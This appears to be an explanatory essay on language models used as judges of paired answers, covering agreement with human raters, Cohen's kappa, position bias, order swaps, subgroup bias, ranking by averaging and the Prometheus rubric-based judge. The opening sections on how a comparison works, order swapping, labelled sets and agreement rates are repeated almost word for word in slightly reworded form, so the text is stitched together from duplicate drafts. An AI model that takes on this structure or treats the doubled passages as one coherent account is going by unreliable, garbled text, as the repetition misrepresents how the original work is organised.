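# Language models as judges of paired answers: overall agreement with people and hidden bias against subgroups

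## How a language model compares two answers and how it is checked

A language model judge is a language model used to evaluate text, usually written by another language model. It can score answers one at a time, rank a whole list, or pick the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names two uses of pairwise comparison: evaluating models automatically and producing feedback from which other models learn. Both require far more comparisons than developers want to pay people to make. So developers collect human verdicts on a small set of pairs, check how often the judge agrees, and use the judge for the rest if agreement seems high enough. A judge that often agrees with people on the small set can still favor some kinds of answer, such as long ones or ones from a particular model.

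### One comparison, step by step

The judge receives a single prompt containing instructions, a user's question and two answers labelled A and B. A widely known version comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The researchers instruct the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and end with a code for A, B or a tie. They also instruct it to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) used a plainer prompt, in which they ask the judge which response better serves the user's request, allow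 three sentences of justification, and require the verdict on the last line.

Telling a model to ignore the order of two answers doesn't guarantee that the order has no effect. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first, and both times it explained that its choice was more detailed. It credited GPT-3.5's answer with covering dress code and language, and Vicuna's with covering titles and eye contact. Each answer does cover the topics GPT-4 named, so someone who read only one of the explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

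The usual precaution is an order swap: run the judge twice, with the answers in opposite positions. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, sort the possible results into four:

- the same answer wins both times;
- the same position wins both times, so the winning answer changes;
- the judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other;
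- the judge declares a tie in both.

When they did not allow ties, their judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. These rates are probably near the worst to expect, because the summaries were almost paraphrases of each other and nearly equal in length. Han and Kim allowed ties and used ordinary chatbot answers. Their five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, gave the same result in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs.

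When the verdict changes after the answers are swapped, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, so an answer wins only if it wins in both positions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends either a tie or a human review. For large batches, an option that takes less computation is to order the answers at random, run each pair once, and rely on the position effects to cancel in the average.

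Swapping the order of the answers exposes only errors that depend on position. A judge that favours longer answers will favour the longer one in both orders, so it will look consistent despite its bias.

### Labelled sets, agreement and kappa

To check a model's verdicts, developers need a labelled set, meaning pairs of answers that people have also judged. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer all 80 questions and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Each person judged at least 20 questions without knowing which models had written the answers. Many labelled sets are much smaller. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of dementia-care dialogue, used 400 pairs with three votes each and took the majority vote as the label. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) used 39 items, which six people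 labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The agreement rate is the share of labelled pairs on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. A few choices in how it is measured change it a lot.

The agreement rate depends partly on how the analyst treats ties. Two raters who pick at random among answer A, answer B and a tie will agree a third of the time. If the analyst drops every tie, they will agree half the time. Partly for this reason, the same GPT-4 judge agreed with people on 66% of MT-Bench votes with ties included and on 85% without them.

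"The human verdict" also needs defining when several people vote. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that outputs A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other, by matching the majority. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics*, the judge agreed with individual annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 55% of the time. Both numbers are low partly because 21 of the 39 items were deliberately chosen from those on which the judge's repeated runs had produced conflicting results.

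The choice of human raters matters at least as much. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two separate panels. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of the three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowdworkers. The judge scored each summary separately rather than comparing pairs, but I see no reason why the choice of raters wouldn't also affect agreement on pairs.

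## How a language model compares two answers and how it is checked

A language model judge is a language model that people use to evaluate text, usually text that another language model wrote. It can score answers one at a time, rank a list, or pick the better of two answers, which is called pairwise comparison. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names two uses of pairwise judging: evaluating models automatically and producing feedback that other models learn from. Both need far more comparisons than developers want to pay people to make. So developers collect human verdicts on a small set of pairs, check how often the judge gives the same verdict, and use the judge for the rest if it agrees often enough. A judge that agrees with people on the small set can still favor some kinds of answer, such as long ones or ones from a particular model.

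### One comparison, step by step

The judge receives a single prompt containing instructions, a user's question and two answers labeled A and B. A widely known version of this prompt comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The paper's prompt tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and end with a code for A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. A plainer prompt in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) asks which response better serves the user's request, allows three sentences of justification, and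 requires the verdict on the last line.

A model told to ignore the order of two answers may still be influenced by it. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first. When it chose GPT-3.5's, it explained that the answer was more detailed and covered dress code and language. When the order was swapped, it explained that Vicuna's was more detailed and covered titles and eye contact. The answers do cover those topics, so someone who read only one of the explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

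The usual precaution is an order swap: run the judge twice, with the answers in opposite positions. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, sort the possible results into four:

- the same answer wins both times;
- the same position wins both times, so the winning answer changes;
- the judge declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other;
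- the judge declares a tie in both.

When they gave their judges no tie option, the judges chose the same position before and after the summaries were swapped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Those rates are probably near the high end of what to expect, because the summaries were almost paraphrases of each other and nearly equal in length. Han and Kim allowed ties and used ordinary chatbot answers. Their five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, gave the same result in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs.

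When the two orders give different verdicts, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, so an answer wins only if it wins in both positions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends either a tie or a human review. For large batches, evaluators can save computation by placing the answers in random order, running each pair once, and relying on the position effects to cancel in the average.

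Swapping the order of the two answers exposes only errors that depend on position. A judge that favours longer answers will tend to pick the longer one in both orders, so it will look consistent despite this bias.

### Labelled sets, agreement and kappa

To check the verdicts, developers need a labelled set, which is a set of pairs that people have also judged. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer all 80 questions and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged at least 20 questions without knowing which models had written the answers. This produced about 3,000 votes. Other labelled sets are much smaller. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on dementia-care dialogue, used 400 pairs with three votes each and took the majority as the label. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) used 39 items, which six people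 labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The agreement rate is the share of labelled pairs on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. The rate depends heavily on a few choices about how to measure it.

The rate of agreement depends partly on how ties are counted. Two raters who pick at random among A, B and tie will agree a third of the time, but if the analyst drops every tie, they will agree half the time. A GPT-4 judge agreed with people on 66% of MT-Bench votes with ties included and on 85% without them.

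When several people vote, "the human verdict" can mean the majority's choice or each person's vote. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that outputs A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other by siding with the majority. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics*, the judge agreed with individual annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 55% of the time. The choice of items probably lowered both figures, because the judge's own runs had conflicted on 21 of the 39.

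A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people rated the texts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two separate panels. The scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. The judge scored single texts rather than comparing pairs, but pairwise labels also come from panels, so the same could happen there.

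Then there is luck. Two raters who both choose A most of the time will often coincide even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each rater gave verdicts at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians, A and C, classify the same 20 fetal heart-rate traces. The same arithmetic applies when the two raters are a language model and a person.

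| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Obstetricians A and C agree on 6 + 11 = 17 traces, so $p_o$ = 0.85. A labels 30% of the traces abnormal and C labels 45%. By chance, they would both choose "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the traces and both choose "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so $p_e$ = 0.52. Kappa is then 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to read in terms of disagreement. Here, the two obstetricians disagree about 0.31 times as often as they would by chance. If ties are possible, $p_e$ has a third product added and nothing else changes.

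Reported kappas for judges vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median of 0.78 across ten studies that compared judges with human experts. The median for Han and Kim's five judges was 0.22. This gap is not evidence that their judges were worse, because each of Han and Kim's pairs carried only one vote, from one website visitor. They had also removed pairs that the visitor called a tie but still let the judges declare ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement.

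### Ranking systems and deciding single cases

How much a low kappa matters depends on how people use the verdicts. Some pool them over many questions to find out which system is better overall, while others want a decision about one particular pair of answers.

A ranking can be accurate even when the judge makes many scattered errors. Han and Kim had their judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed poorly with the individual votes (kappa 0.27), but its ranking ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking. For 22 of the 23 pairs where voters had a clear preference, 25 verdicts from Haiku were enough to recover that preference reliably.

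Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain part of this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. The model gives each item $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

If two items are about equally strong, the model gives each about a 50% chance of winning, and a wrong verdict does very little harm to the ranking. A wrong verdict on two items that are far apart in strength does much more harm. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all picked the human winner on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges that made more of their mistakes on far-apart pairs produced clearly worse rankings, so the agreement rate alone doesn't determine how good a ranking is.

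Averaging over many verdicts doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on answers to mathematics problems and often found accuracy above 80%. The same judges ranked models well, but the paper advises against relying fully on individual verdicts, above all in law and health care, since as many as one in five could be wrong. Today's models are much better at mathematics, so the error rate on such problems should be lower now, but correct verdicts on other pairs still don't help a person affected by a wrong one.

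Averaging also fails for rankings when the errors don't cancel. In Han and Kim's data, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never settled on the voters' preference for 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs of systems, at any sample size up to 100 verdicts. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its result.)

### Subgroups and errors that lean one way

A subgroup is the set of pairs that share some attribute. The attribute can describe an answer, such as which model wrote it; the question, such as whether it asks for a proof or a poem; or the pair as a whole, such as a large gap in length between the two answers. Each pair belongs to many subgroups at once.

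A judge has subgroup bias when its errors within a subgroup of pairs favor one kind of answer over the other. Suppose that in 100 pairs where one answer is much longer, people prefer the longer answer in 50 and the shorter in 50. Two judges each disagree with people on 20 of these pairs. The noisy judge errs ten times toward the longer answer and ten times toward the shorter, so longer answers still win 50 times. The biased judge errs toward the longer answer all 20 times, so longer answers win 70 times. Both judges have an agreement rate of 80% and a kappa of 0.6, because $p_e$ is 0.5 for each. To tell them apart, someone has to count the errors in each direction.

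The obstetricians' table has the same feature. C labelled all three disputed traces abnormal and A labelled them normal, but three cases are too few to infer a habit.

Measurements on actual judges show both patterns. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases in which a judge's answers conflicted after the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose the second position both times in 794 and the first position both times in one, with no clear pattern in the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, of which 68 leaned to the second position, 38 to the first, and 36 to neither. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied the same reasoning to a judge that checks whether a legal answer matches a reference answer. That judge erred only by being too strict, whereas a noisy judge would also be too lenient in some cases.

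A ranking of systems can also fail to reveal a judge's bias. For each judge, Han and Kim simulated a version with the same number of disagreements placed at random, and the real judge's match with the human ranking fell within the simulated range. With only nine systems, they couldn't distinguish bias from noise using the ranking alone. When they split the same verdicts by the company behind each answer, they found consistent leanings. Calling these leanings "errors" assumes that the voters were right, which the comparison cannot establish.

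### Three views of what makes a judge trustworthy

Zheng and colleagues hold that a language model can be used in place of human judges once it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The work on Prometheus, a family of models built for judging, supports the view that trust should rest on written criteria and on reasons that a person can inspect. A third view is that neither is enough, and that developers have to test for bias in each subgroup separately. These views differ mainly on what a high agreement rate shows about bias.

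## The view that overall agreement with people is enough

Two careful people who read the same pair of answers often prefer different ones, and neither has to be wrong. Evaluators still accept a verdict from one qualified person. The argument is that if a language model agrees with that person as often as a second qualified person would, using the model instead of the second person loses nothing and saves a lot of time. The model will get some pairs wrong, but so do people, and errors in opposite directions cancel when the aim is to rank systems.

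Zheng and colleagues had another reason to treat human preference as the standard. Tests with fixed answers couldn't distinguish chat models from the base models they were built on, although users strongly preferred the chat models. Older automatic measures compare an answer's wording with a reference, which doesn't work for a travel blog post that could be written well in many ways. The researchers wanted to know which answers people prefer, so a judge that predicts those preferences is good for their purpose.

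Automated grading can save a lot of time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

### What MT-Bench measured

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. In one, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, so some pairs of answers are close in quality and others are very uneven.

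The 58 labellers read instructions much like the judge's, with an added request to use ties sparingly. They could skip up to five questions, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution. These are the agreement rates for the first part of each question:

| Raters compared | Agreement with ties | Votes | Agreement without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
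| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 54% | 1,341 | 85% | 648 |
| Two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| The human majority and a person | 81% | 892 | 90% | 631 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model can stand in for human raters of chatbot answers. On the first questions, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. On the follow-up questions, the two rates were about equal. GPT-4 again agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without, while people agreed with each other 67% and 82% of the time. On 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 64% of the time with ties and 87% without.

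Leaving out ties reduces GPT-4's count from 1,343 votes to 859, so the 85% figure excludes 36% of them. The excluded votes include those where the person or GPT-4 called a tie, and those where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, which the researchers also record as a tie. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of these 484 votes. By the same calculation, two people agreed on a little over a quarter of the votes excluded from their comparison.

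The tie-free figure can also make a weak judge look strong. Claude-v1 reached 85% agreement, the same as GPT-4, but fewer than half of its votes remained once ties were removed. Whenever its verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, the pair counted as a tie and dropped out of the calculation.

The last row of the table shows the highest agreement with individual voters that a judge could reach, which it would get by siding with the majority every time. This ceiling is probably a little high, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. GPT-4 was 5 points below it without ties and 15 points below it with ties. So a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still improve a lot, especially in recognising when two answers are equally good.

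### Later versions of the same standard

Researchers still justify model judges by their overall agreement with people. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts and a model scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of between 0.45 and 0.64, and the model agreed with the experts at a similar level. The researchers then used the model alone for the rest of their analysis.

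*Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied a stricter standard to 54 judges. The scores of 36 judges correlated with people's at 0.80 or more, but only 27 reached the top tier once the researchers compared each judge's kappa with the average kappa between people, 0.801. A judge that scores every answer one point too high can correlate perfectly with people, but it rarely gives the same score, which lowers its kappa.

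Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. Their test needs only a modest labelled sample, but the same people have to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement with the following procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed.
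2. For each item, draw a fixed number of human labels to form a panel.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of those labels with the model's.
4. Repeat many times and compare the agreement within the two kinds of panel.

The test supports using the model if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human ones, within a set margin. About 100 items are often enough, so the test takes little work. But a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data would contribute only about ten items, so a judge could be biased against it and still pass.

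How researchers express the comparison also matters. In *MKA* (2026), a model marks professional work as passing or failing individual criteria. It agrees with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, and the raters agree with each other on 99.8%. *MKA* describes this as 96.4% of the human level. But the model disagrees with a person on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% rate at which people disagree with each other. The model's kappa of 0.911 is still very high, and a 3.8% disagreement rate would be fine for many purposes.

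A harder problem is that groups of human raters can have different standards. Narayanan's judge tracked the three experts' ratings far better than the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, since their averaged ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. A test of whether the judge can replace a person could therefore succeed with the experts and fail with the crowdworkers, and an expert might fail with the crowdworkers too.

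Arena, which runs the voting site, has gone furthest in pursuing agreement with people, training a scoring model directly on millions of visitors' votes. The model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. That is an improvement if the goal is to match voters' preferences, but a model trained on votes can also learn any biases the voters have.

### Correcting for chance and for ties

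The MT-Bench percentages look less impressive after a correction for chance. With chance agreement set at one in three with ties and one in two without, GPT-4's figures become:

$$\frac{0.66 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.49 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

These figures only approximate Cohen's kappa, because they assume that each verdict is equally common. The same calculation for two people gives about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without. The correction lowers the figures for both GPT-4 and people, but GPT-4 still does about as well as a person.

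Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, checked whether newer models do better. They tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026, with the models' reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. They used three sets of pairs:

| Set | Pairs | What the label records | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | which answer an expert labeller preferred, or a tie | 0.376 to 0.511 |
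| JudgeBench | 350 | which answer is objectively correct | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | which answer the benchmark marks as the better one | 0.616 to 0.898 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, on average 38.6 percentage points above kappa. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They warn that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

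Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on this set, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511, a gap of about 34 points. Correcting 84.9% for a one-in-two chance of agreement gives about 0.70, which accounts for 15 of those points. The other 19 come from counting ties in kappa but not in raw agreement. Averaged over the 21 judges, the gap is 38.6 points, of which chance accounts for roughly 17 and ties for about 22.

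RewardBench can be used to check this because its labels include no ties. Applying the same correction to Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement on RewardBench gives 0.91, close to the kappa of 0.898 that Norman and colleagues report. So when the labels have no ties, chance explains most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa.

People who hold the agreement view can accept all of this. The judges' kappas of 0.376 to 0.511 should be compared with the kappa between people on the same kind of data, which by the rough calculation above is 0.45 on first questions and 0.50 on follow-ups. The judges' range includes both values. Norman and colleagues show that "85% agreement" sounds better than it is, but not that the judges agree with people less than people agree with each other.

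Their results suggest that MT-Bench no longer distinguishes between strong judges. GPT-5.4's kappa on JudgeBench is nearly double GPT-4o's (0.606 compared with 0.309), but their kappas on MT-Bench are almost the same (0.457 and 0.451). This is probably because people disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can predict a single vote. A judge can become much better at recognising correct answers while its agreement with people barely changes. The ranking of judges also changes considerably from one benchmark to another.

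### Why errors can average out

The argument about rankings has a simple mathematical core. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on a share $w_H$ of questions, and the judge reverses a share $e$ of those preferences at random. The judge then prefers X on a share $w_J = w_H(1-e) + (1-w_H)e$, which rearranges to

$$w_J - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)\left(w_H - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If people prefer system X on 60% of questions and the judge reverses 15% of their verdicts at random, X wins 57% of the time. Random errors shrink the gap between the systems but don't change which system is ahead, as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

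The factor $1 - 2e$ is also the judge's kappa when both verdicts are equally common and there are no ties. The number of verdicts needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap's size. So a judge with a kappa of 0.7 needs about twice as many verdicts as people would, and a judge with a kappa of 0.2 needs about 25 times as many. Model verdicts are cheap, so developers can often afford the extra ones.

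A consistent leaning has a different effect. If the judge also leans toward Y by an amount $b$, then

$$w_J - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)\left(w_H - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - b$$

With a leaning of 8 percentage points, X's share in the example falls from 57% to 49%, and Y comes out ahead. Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce $b$, so it only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong order.

Early evidence supported relying on overall agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that the six models' win rates with GPT-4 as the judge closely tracked their win rates with human judges. LMSYS (2024), which created Chatbot Arena, found a correlation of 91.3% between MT-Bench's ranking of 20 top models and the ranking by the site's visitors. But MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of model pairs with 95% confidence. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises a similar problem with judges of search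 engines. A judge's ranking can correlate highly with the human one because the judge gets the easy comparisons right, and in that case the correlation is weak evidence that the judge can pick out the best system.

Han and Kim tested the averaging argument on current judges. Before collecting the main data, they predicted that the judges would agree poorly with single votes but rank the nine systems much as people do. They expected a median Kendall's tau above 0.8, where 1 means two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.67, and the five judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best, ahead of the larger Claude models.

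The strongest evidence for averaging comes from the two best judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite. Each needed only 25 verdicts to recover the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 clear-cut pairs of systems, while human votes needed a sample of 50 or more on eight of the pairs. The formula above predicts that Haiku, with a kappa of 0.27, would need about 14 times as many verdicts as people. It is wrong here because it treats each vote as the truth, when a single website visitor's vote is a noisy sign of what visitors in general prefer, and noisier than one of Haiku's verdicts.

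It is hard to know in advance which judges are like Haiku. Han and Kim examined a common substitute for human labels, accepting a conclusion only if judges from two providers agree on it. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were right on 22, so requiring agreement did not improve on either judge alone. GPT-6 Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku raised Luna's accuracy to 7 out of 8 but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. An evaluator without human votes would see agreement in both cases but could not directly tell how reliable it was.

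A majority vote of all five judges didn't beat the best single judge either. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. Supporters of the agreement view already do something similar, but the labels have to be used to check whether the judge ranks systems correctly, which a kappa on single votes doesn't measure.

### Position bias

The best-known bias is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first question twice and showed each pair of similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same result both times on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. GPT-4 favoured the first answer on 30.0% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 75.0%. Claude-v1's share fell to 11.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants,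 so part of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

Position seems to matter most when the two answers are similar in quality, so such pairs are a hard test of a judge's consistency. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of pairs.

Norman and colleagues used a different measure. They ran each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Across their 21 judges, this ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, GPT-4's result in 2023 comes to about 0.125 on the same scale and Claude-v1's to about 0.375. The best judges have clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2023 pairs were harder.

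This measure gives the net leaning, so it can be close to zero for a judge that is often affected by order. GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order on 13.7% of pairs, but it scored only 0.013 because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Such changes do little harm to a ranking, but they matter to someone who relies on a single verdict.

The largest values also need caution. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs in a separate set of runs. That many changes could move the first position's share by at most about 0.095, unless ties count against it. The scores are probably more useful for comparing judges than as exact measurements.

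A model's position bias can also vary from one setup to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a mild bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* it leaned heavily toward the second position when it compared summaries. Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt can reverse the direction of the bias. The judges in their study compared two summaries of a news article and usually favoured the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary 3.6 times as often as the first when the article came last, and the first summary 52 times as often as the second when the article came first.

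### Repeatable but biased judges

Some developers check a judge by running it again on the same pairs. Norman and colleagues did this three to five times per pair and measured agreement between the runs using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two raters. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of the judges tested this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. These two also had the largest position biases of the 21 judges, at 0.192 and 0.125.

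This result, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, has a simple explanation. They ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output each time. The same prompt then produces nearly the same verdict on every run, with any preference for a position repeated too. Repeating the prompt reveals only random variation, so detecting position bias requires changing the order of the answers. High repeatability doesn't imply position bias either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 for repeatability and only 0.038 for position bias.

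They recommend that developers report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each comparison at least three times and use at least two benchmarks. These steps would catch position bias and random variation, but not necessarily a bias toward long answers or one company's models, because none of them requires developers to count errors separately for those groups.

### The order swap as a reply

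Judging each pair in both orders gives supporters of the agreement view a good reply to position bias, because a preference for one position can't make the same answer win both times. Zheng and colleagues did this before calculating GPT-4's agreement rates of 66% and 85%, so position bias undermines those figures only by turning some verdicts into ties.

There is also evidence that verdicts unchanged by the swap are consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which the judge chose the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, where the judge prefers the first summary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the worst settings, though, only 117 to 161 of the 800 sets met this condition, so the method usually gave no clear ranking. Letting the judge declare a tie and having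 it assess the summaries criterion by criterion reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

More consistent verdicts aren't always more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency on similar answers rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

The swap worked because researchers already suspected that order mattered and could test it without human labels. Moving an answer from first to second place doesn't change its quality, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Zarei and colleagues point out that this holds whatever the true ranking is.

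Agreement with people would have been a poor way to discover position bias. Claude-v1 matched GPT-4's 85% agreement with people when ties were excluded, even though its verdict depended on the order of the answers for most of the similar pairs. Other biases are harder to test. Shortening an answer usually changes what it contains, and Zheng and colleagues note that they couldn't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. If the verdict changes after such an edit, the cause may be a real difference in quality rather than bias.

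## The view that written criteria and reasons make a judge trustworthy

A high agreement rate shows that a judge usually picks the answers people pick, but not why. Supporters of written criteria want to define "better" before the judge starts. If the prompt asks only which answer is better, the judge has to supply its own definition, and a preference for length or a familiar style can affect its choice. A prompt that states one criterion, explains what each score means and includes a reference answer leaves less room for such preferences. If the judge also has to write its reasons, a person can check whether they are true and concern the criterion.

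Criteria also help where general preference is the wrong standard. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a developer who wants to know whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss. Visitors to a voting website never answered that question, so a judge's agreement with their votes is little evidence that it can assess formality. The researchers also wanted a judge that anyone could download, because a company can change a model like GPT-4 without notice, which makes an old evaluation impossible to repeat.

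In one example, Prometheus graded an answer meant to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student. The criterion in the rubric (a written criterion with a description of each score) was whether a non-expert could understand the answer. Prometheus gave it 3 out of 5 and listed words that might confuse a student, such as "chloroplasts". This is appealing because a teacher can agree or disagree with the assessment without knowing anything about the model.

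### How Prometheus scores an answer

Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus, a version of Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat, to score single answers. It comes in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The prompt contains the user's instruction, the answer to evaluate, the rubric, and a reference answer that would earn the top score. The judge can compare the answer with the reference, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. It writes feedback and then gives a score from 1 to 5.

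GPT-4 wrote almost all of the training data:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000.
2. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer.
3. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5, along with feedback explaining the score.

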